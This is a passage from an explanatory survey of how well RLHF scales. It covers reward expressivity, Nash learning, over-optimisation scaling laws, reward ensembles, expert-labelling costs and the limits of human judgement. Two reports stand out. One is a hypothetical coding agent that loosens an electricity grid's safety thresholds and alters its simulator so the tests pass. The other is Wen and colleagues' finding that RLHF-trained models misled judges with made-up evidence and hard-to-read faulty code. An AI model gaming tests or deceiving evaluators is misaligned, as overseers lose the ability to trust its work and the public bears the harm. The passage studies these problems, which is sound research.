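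Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove a different kind of limit. A Markov reward depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened before. Imagine a text of two paragraphs that should use either British or American spelling throughout, and a reward that scores each paragraph without regard to the other. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the rewards for British spelling in the first and second paragraph, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ those for American spelling. Then

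$$(b_1 + b_2) + (a_1 + a_2) = (b_1 + a_2) + (a_1 + b_2)$$

The left side is the total reward of the two consistent texts, and the right side is the total reward of the two mixed texts. These totals are equal, so the consistent texts cannot both score higher than both mixed ones. Abel and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent must always move in the same direction on a grid. They also generated random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable Markov reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions for when such a reward exists for several classes of task, including those with multiple objectives.

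This limit doesn't apply when a language model receives one score per answer, because the grader can read the whole text and reward consistent spelling directly. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that such rewards are hard to learn. So a reward model that reads a month of work could represent the right judgement but might need a great many examples to learn it.

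A score for each answer still can't express a preference about the answers as a group. If users want a model to write stories that differ from one another, that variety can't be judged from a single story. A model that maximised the average reward would write the highest-scoring story every time, and only the KL penalty preserves some of the starting model's variety.

### More criteria, more trade-offs

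Complex work usually has to satisfy more criteria. A grader might judge a large program on correctness, security, speed, readability and cost. If three criteria rank three answers independently and at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, form a cycle. Nine answers contain 84 groups of three, so between four and five of them would form cycles on average. Real criteria often agree, which makes cycles rarer.

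*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models, and looked for cycles in a benchmark of 57 academic subjects. It found them in 51. A subject counted if any of 20 combinations of three measurements produced even one cycle among all the models. The result shows that conflicting criteria easily produce some cycles, but not that most comparisons belong to one.

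A single score also hides which criterion an answer failed. *STAGE* (2026) includes two baselines that reduce 15 criteria to one number, either by asking a language model for an overall mark from 1 to 5 or by averaging 15 separate scores. Fifteen marks from 1 to 5 can carry up to 35 bits of information, while one mark can carry only 2.3. If the 15 scores are weighted equally, a drop from 5 to 1 on security lowers the average by about 0.27 points, and one extra point on each of four other criteria cancels it out. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions, a weighted sum also reduces the differences in reward between a model's attempts, which can weaken the training signal. The paper instead trains on different criteria in turn.

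Developers who keep separate scores can put off choosing weights, but they usually still have to choose them, because each training step changes the parameters in a single direction. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most methods with several rewards still combine them into one number. However, separate scores let developers change the weights later or set a minimum for each criterion.

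None of these results measures how the loss grows with the length of a task, and length alone may not matter. Renaming a function across several hundred files takes many steps, but the program either still works or it doesn't. The loss should be greatest for tasks like research plans, where quality has many aspects and experts weigh them differently.

### Training on comparisons without a score

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It reads two answers together and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so it can represent the three-rater cycle exactly. Training then looks for the policy

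$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from a rival policy $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player in a game can gain by changing strategy alone. In the three-rater cycle, the equilibrium policy writes each answer a third of the time. A policy that always writes A would lose to C two times out of three, while the equal mixture at least ties with every rival. In the 60–40 example, the equilibrium policy always writes A.

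Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures suit a divided population. In their example with three nearly equal groups, maximising the reward gives everyone the same answer. A tiny change in the groups' sizes switches that answer to another, but changes the equilibrium only slightly. Still, a random choice is a poor way to settle some disagreements, such as whether a request is dangerous. A model that fulfils the request a third of the time is unlikely to satisfy any of the raters.

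Nash learning doesn't help the low-income students either. Four students in five prefer answers that leave out the grant, so the equilibrium leaves it out too. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst case than Nash learning, but in the example above it provides only 40% of the achievable benefit.

The method also uses one number per answer during training. The policy generates an answer, and a mixture of the current and starting policies generates a second answer for comparison. The preference model's probability that the first answer is preferred, minus one-half, replaces the reward. The policy still gets no information about which step of a long answer made it better or worse than the other.

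### Measuring the cost in practice

Munos and colleagues compared twelve versions of their method with RLHF on summarisation, using a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred only five of the versions to the RLHF model, one of them by a tenth of a percentage point. It preferred the best version 59.8% of the time. A later survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), repeats the 59.8% figure and adds that the optimisation is harder than in RLHF. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show either approach to be superior, partly because the quality of the preference and reward models also affects the results.

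*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains over RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The method also beat other Nash methods by exploring a wider range of answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain over RLHF came from dropping the score.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, test the scalar assumption more directly. They keep the ordinary reward $r$ and add a term that can represent cycles:

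$$s(y_i, y_j) = r(y_i) - r(y_j) + v_i^\top W v_j$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds that people prefer answer $y_i$ to $y_j$, and each $v$ is a list of numbers that the model assigns to an answer. The matrix $W$ makes the last term change sign when the two answers swap places. In the simplest case, each $v$ is an arrow on a circle and the last term is the sine of the angle between two arrows. If three answers have arrows 120 degrees apart, each has a 70% chance of beating the next one around the circle, close to the two-to-one majorities in the three-rater cycle.

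On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, the combined model consistently outperformed both the Bradley–Terry model and an earlier preference model that can represent cycles. With a small Gemma model, for example, the gain was 1.23%. Assuming a scalar reward therefore appears to reduce accuracy only slightly on this benchmark. But a benchmark that marks some answers as right and others as wrong contains few cycles, and it provides little evidence about work that people judge by conflicting criteria.

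The jailbreak results suggest that more is lost when one dataset mixes different aims. If developers record which aim each rater followed, they can fit separate rewards and decide openly how to combine them. This is harder when raters interpret the same instructions differently without saying so. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that developers cannot identify these hidden groups of raters from comparisons between two answers and need rankings of at least three. InstructGPT's labellers produced such rankings, but the training split them into pairs.

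## What happens when a model is optimised hard against a learned reward?

A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will overrate some answers, even where a single score could represent people's preferences perfectly. Training against that model makes the overrated answers more common along with the good ones, and enough of it leads to over-optimisation, where scores keep rising as the answers get worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

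### A reward model in place of people

To observe over-optimisation, researchers have to measure true quality at many points in training, which takes a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, treating its scores as the true quality of an answer. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the policy's answers.

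They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy stays the same but writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from the original policy is then $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The other method was PPO, without a KL penalty. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's gold score to 0. The gold scores followed these curves:

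$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $b$ sets how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, beyond which the model is worse than it was before training. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

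With a larger proxy, the peak came later and was higher. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, while $b$ fell smoothly. For example, if $a$ is 1 and $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to one of 20, and the best gold score rises from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many distinct comparisons did. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

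A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation against the learned reward than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length when more length no longer helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. The average gold score then rises by half a point for each extra point of proxy score, so it improves more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

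One test question in Gao and colleagues' experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. When it chose from 30,000, it picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how well a proxy copies a judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between a judge's labels and what people really want is another source of over-optimisation, which they did not capture.

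### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people.

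With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formulas for reinforcement learning and best-of-n both fitted the win rates about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation for it.

The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, and the largest was less prone to it. Gao and colleagues had found that the policy's size made little difference, but in DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy also means a better reward. Smaller models relied more on the length of an answer, yet correcting for length did not remove the hump. With DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implicit rewards ranked pairs of answers was also almost unrelated to its win rate, so a developer could not tell from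 that accuracy alone when to stop training.

### How much improvement can a set of comparisons support?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question that Gao and colleagues left open, which is how the attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They start from a simplified model. Imagine a large pool of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. Researchers collect $M$ comparisons without knowing the prompt in advance. The policy then sees the comparisons and the prompt and chooses a suitable answer, while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays within a budget $K$. The gain $\Delta$ is the average gold reward of its choice minus that of the starting policy's choice, and it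 satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways. The bound from $K$ uses the fact that a small change in a policy can't greatly change its average reward. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so the reward it gets is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution. A standard inequality about KL divergence then gives, for every $t > 0$,

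$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The bound from $M$ depends on how many of the compared answers suit the prompt. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which at most $2pM$ suit the prompt on average. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, the policy chooses the best of the suitable answers that were compared. The largest of $N$ independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, because very high values are rare. Allowing for the random number of suitable answers gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. This argument doesn't depend on how the comparisons are used, so within the model no method of fitting rewards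 can exceed the bound.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers reveals their full ranking, and the policy can then pick the best one that suits the prompt. For large budgets, the resulting gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the bound. The result also holds for noisy labels if there are enough of them. It suggests that the KL budget should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

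If the KL budget is large enough and $p$ is close to 1, the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so the attainable gain rises by about 40% ($\sqrt{12.6/6.4} \approx 1.40$). Another 40% would take more than 50 billion comparisons, and doubling the gain always means raising their number to the fourth power. The increase is larger when few of the comparisons are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 0.01$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles the gain, but growth still slows as $M$ increases.

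### Testing the square-root-log law

Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They took 1,000 prompts from conversations on a public chatbot comparison site, and a small Qwen model wrote 300 pairs of answers to each. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold gain from best-of-n sampling at any $n$.

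The researchers then fitted four curves to these peak gains. The table shows what share of the variation each curve accounts for. In the noisy versions, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preferences.

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
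| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The gain clearly grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons or its square root. $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$ are harder to tell apart because their curves have almost the same shape over this range. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy. The distinction matters for forecasts because only under $\log M$ would every tenfold increase in comparisons add the same amount to the gain.

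Each fitted curve could start at any height, so the experiment tests the shape of the growth but not the 40% figure. The measured gain may well have risen by more than 40%, because the first proxy was trained on only two prompts and 600 comparisons, less data than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance.

The theory also assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about any third answer. Every answer in the tests was new to the proxies, so they must have generalised from those they were trained on. The theory represents this generalisation only crudely, through $p$. The gold rewards also weren't exactly normally distributed. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the formula than for the explanation behind it.

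Three further restrictions limit how far the law applies to alignment in practice. First, a reward model judged the answers, so the experiments leave out human error. Second, the researchers chose all the comparisons in advance, whereas developers can collect judgments of the answers a model gives during training. Third, the researchers did not train a policy. They picked answers from a fixed model or, in a second version that gave similar results, reweighted them to approximate what reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce. Training can lead to answers that the starting model would hardly ever write, and a proxy is probably least reliable on those.

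### Diminishing returns in full training runs

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters. Their reward models learned partly from human preferences and partly from labels marking maths and programming solutions as right or wrong. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks, most of them reasoning tests, for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. After SFT alone, the policy scored 50.7.

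| Answers sampled per prompt | Reward model with 9 billion parameters | Reward model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Sampling four times as many answers added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger. Using more prompts did not help much either. On most reasoning tasks, scores rose quickly early in training and then levelled off, although the reward kept rising. On a test of general chat quality, sampling 16 answers per prompt gave clearly worse results than sampling fewer, and the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model had overfitted noise in the human preferences.

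Larger policies also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement in reasoning fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. A stronger policy may have less room to improve on these benchmarks, or a reward model may be of little help to a policy much more capable than itself. In the second case, supervision would have to improve along with the models it supervises. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

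The reward models kept improving with more data, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to the same questions. Using a reward model to pick the best of several answers raised scores considerably more than training a policy against it. Part of the plateau may therefore come from the training method, and a better method could recover some of the loss.

The number of comparisons is only a rough measure of supervision, because their variety also matters. The prompts used to train the policy matter too. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance fell when developers used 20% or 50% of their newly collected training data instead of 10%, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

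### What ensembles and fresh labels can repair

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal answers that some of them overrate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons, starting each model from a different random point. Suppose four models give a flawed answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give a sound answer 1.5. The flawed answer has the higher average, 2 points, but worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so the sound answer ranks higher. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. The flawed answer's variance is 4, so with a multiple of 0.5 its score drops to 0, while the sound answer stays at 1.5 because its variance is zero.

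Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some runs, reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, they saw no over-optimisation with either of these cautious scores. The final gold score was higher than with a single reward model, by up to about 30% when the labels were exact and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With PPO, the ensembles reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which considerably reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a way to build an ensemble with less computation, using a single network with three output layers that did about as well as three separate reward models.

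Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members share. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to accurate ones, five reward models trained on their choices will all score confident answers above accurate ones. An ensemble also adds no information about what people want. It can keep the curve from turning down, but it can't raise the upper bound in Aouad and colleagues' model, because that bound applies to any use of the comparisons.

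Fresh labels do add information. Developers can stop after a while, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve for reinforcement learning. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

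At the best stopping point, this is $k$ times the largest gain from a single round, because every round starts with a reward model whose errors training has not yet exploited. That would be a far better return than $\sqrt{\log M}$, but it comes from a calculation rather than an experiment and assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from round to round. Later rounds would probably bring smaller gains than earlier ones, since more capable policies gained less in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

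There is still reason to expect fresh labels to do better than the square-root-log law suggests. The law's logarithm comes from choosing the best of a limited number of draws from one fixed distribution. An improved policy draws from a better distribution, so comparing its answers can reveal improvements that the starting policy would almost never have produced.

### When would more comparisons stop helping?

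Aouad and colleagues' law describes an efficiency limit, because more comparisons always raise the attainable gain, but the number needed for each further increase rises steeply. Hou and colleagues' plateaus could reflect either kind of limit, since their experiments did not vary task difficulty separately from the amount of supervision.

A blind spot shared by the judges would limit scalability. The experiments with gold models can't detect such a blind spot, because they treat the gold model's judgements as correct by definition.

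A proxy reward can rank every answer correctly and still allow training to lower the true reward. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues on when a proxy is "unhackable", meaning that no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Apart from trivial cases, this requires the proxy and the true reward to rank all policies in the same order, which is much stricter than ranking all answers correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1.9 and 2. A policy that gives the best answer 80% of the time and the worst 20% of the time averages 1.6 on both measures. Switching to always giving the middle answer raises the proxy reward to 1.9 but lowers the true reward to 1. Complete optimisation would still find the best answer here, so the harm depends on which policies training can reach.

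Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider very capable agents that act in the world and are rewarded only for outcomes. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could hardly do this much damage. The designers could rule out this trick once they knew of it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

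Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a safe reward must contain if designers fix it before the agent learns about its environment:

$$I \;\ge\; \frac{1}{q}\left(v \log_2 \frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits the proxy reward contains about the true reward, and $v$ is the average true reward below which the result counts as catastrophic. $u$ is roughly the average true reward when the agent maximises an arbitrary reward unrelated to what people want. The expression in brackets grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Designers can't know which safe outcomes will be achievable, so the reward has to identify on the order of $1/q$ of them, where $q$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome.

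If $v$ is 0.5, $u$ is 0.01 and $q$ is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A comparison carries at most one bit, so the designers would need at least that many comparisons, which is expensive but conceivable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the coding agent could require far more information, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Even this is strictly an efficiency limit, because enough information would solve the problem, but in practice it would be a scalability limit, since nobody could supply that much.

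The numbers depend heavily on how far a reward generalises. The basic theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version groups outcomes of equal value, but Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps if an agent can achieve either all the outcomes in a group or none of them. That seems too pessimistic for broad groups. For example, a vast number of different histories fit the description "the grid runs all year without a blackout", and a capable agent is much more likely to achieve at least one of them than any particular one.

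They also prove a more hopeful result, that under a mild condition, some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation will leave the designers better off than an agent with no information would, however few bits the designers can provide. This resembles the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. The falling part is not necessarily catastrophic, since a model can be well past its peak and still be better than the one developers started with. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore measures harm against what would have happened without the agent, not against the best possible result.

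The theorem does not apply if designers can revise the reward while the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues consider this approach promising but have not tested it. It would work only if people could recognise a bad outcome in time to correct the reward.

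## What happens when a task is too long or too hard for people to judge?

People can usually tell when a short answer is bad. But a competent reviewer might need days to find a fault in a month of an agent's work, and there might be faults that no reviewer the developer could hire would find.

### The cost of expert judgement

Suppose a developer wants 30,000 judgements, slightly fewer than the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data. At two minutes each, the judgements take 1,000 hours. If each takes eight hours, because a reviewer has to test a large program or check a research report against its data, they take 240,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for 120 people.

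Longer tasks also tend to need more expensive judges. Much of this work goes through companies such as Mercor, a San Francisco firm that recruits professionals to write and grade training data for AI developers. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (2026), cites Mercor's figures of $111 an hour on average for its experts and $31 for AI trainers in general. At those rates, the two-minute judgements would cost $31,000 and the eight-hour ones $26.6 million, about 860 times as much, because each judgement takes 240 times as long and the hourly pay is about 3.6 times as high.

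Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, so the larger dataset would occupy all its experts for about a week. A leading developer could afford such a dataset for one important skill, but would find it hard to do the same for hundreds. Experts are also scarce. Mercor's chief executive says demand is three to four times what the company can supply, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

People with the rarest skills cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour, the 240,000 hours would cost $96 million. But advertised rates are a poor guide to typical pay. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, in *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*,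 mentions offers of up to $1,000 an hour for partners in venture capital firms, but puts Mercor's average at about $105.

Demonstrations take no less time, because an expert has to do the whole task. InstructGPT's 12,725 training demonstrations would take about 100,000 hours if each took an eight-hour day. Developers can save some of this time by asking experts for grading criteria, which can be reused. The Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made the answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria. If an expert takes eight hours to write a list and a model uses it to grade 10,000 answers, the expert's time comes to about three seconds per answer, but the list covers only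 what the expert thought of in advance.

Useful questions become harder to write as models improve. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* (2025), a linguistics expert told The Information that he used to find three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't do. With GPT-5 he found only one or two, so each useful task took him roughly twice as long. Dagens PS describes a mathematician who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, then watches ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. These are anecdotes, but they also suggest that the training works. According to Al Bayan, projects in a speciality shrink once a model has learned the skill well enough, so any one skill may need this expert work only temporarily.

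Long tasks also make models harder to evaluate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) is by METR, an organisation that studies how well AI systems work on their own. It measures a model's ability as the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time skilled people need for the task. METR therefore needs to know how long each task takes people. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only 5 of them, one fewer than in the earlier version, and estimated the times for the other 26. Claude Opus 4.5's result was 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729. That range covers chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but not errors in the estimated human times.

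All of this amounts to an efficiency limit. Whether a scalability limit follows depends on how often the judges are right.

### Why judgement might fall behind

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, assume that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. This assumption resembles Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis about reward models, but is about human effort. It fails for a bare yes-or-no question, because judging an answer may mean working it out from scratch. Leike and colleagues expect it to hold again if the model also has to explain its answer.

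They also list outcomes that people may be unable to judge unaided because they are very technical, such as machine code, very complex, such as a corporate network, or delayed in their effects, such as the release of a new gene into an ecosystem. Leike (2023) generalized the argument in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Models can do harder tasks as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". He expected RLHF to start failing when models pass that level.

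The argument requires only that human judgement improve more slowly than models do. It can also hold if judging a task is easier than doing it, because checking a large program for subtle bugs may be easier than writing it and still be too hard for a person.

Even when people can apply their criteria, the criteria may be incomplete, and noticing a missing one can take more knowledge than meeting all the others. For example, a banker in 2007 could have checked whether an investment strategy offered high returns at low measured risk. To see that the risk measure was wrong, he would have needed to understand the housing market better than most professionals did.

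A short calculation shows why training might exploit such gaps. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are correct, $m$ the share of correct answers that a judge rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge then approves this share of all answers:

$$A = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

Training on the judge's approval raises $A$. One more percentage point of correct answers raises $A$ by $1-m-f$ points, while making mistakes convincing enough to raise $f$ by one point raises it by $1-p$ points. If the model is right 90% of the time and $m$ and $f$ are both 10%, a point of correctness adds 0.8 points to $A$ and a point of persuasiveness adds 0.1. If the model is right half the time, and the judge rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones, correctness adds 0.4 and persuasiveness 0.5. Harder tasks lower $p$ and raise $f$, and both changes make persuasiveness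 relatively more rewarding. The effect of training also depends on whether correctness or persuasiveness is easier for the model to learn.

### Models that convinced more people without improving

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this prediction with human judges. It used two tasks whose answers could be checked. In the first, based on the QuALITY dataset, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. In the second, based on the APPS programming benchmark, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every unit test (34 on average).

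For question answering, Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. Their judges in a pilot study had mostly tested programs with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts almost as strongly as the judges' verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

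Thirty-five people recruited through a freelancing site, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each question-answering output. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The table's middle column gives the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the last column gives the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted.

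| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The judges tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. The trained models made up more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests a judge thought to write. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled judges far less often.

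When judges choose between two options, an error rate above 50% means that adding judges can make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose 101 judges vote on each question, each wrong independently at the average rate in the first row of the table. The majority would be right about 93% of the time before RLHF and about 4% of the time afterwards. Real judges' errors cluster on particular questions, so actual votes would be less extreme. Still, this is the clearest way for a cost problem to become a scalability limit, because paying for more judges may no longer help.

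Wen and colleagues made the tasks hard to judge by limiting time. A person would have to read at about five times normal speed to finish the passage in three minutes. With more time, readers could determine the answers, and longer tests could expose the programs' faults. The time limit is realistic for hurried raters, but the results don't show what would happen with careful ones.

### A dispute about the experiment

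Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a more serious problem. During training, the program cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward models did not see the passage at all. The policy had almost no way to raise $p$ in the formula above, so it could increase its reward only by sounding more convincing. In their reproduction, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

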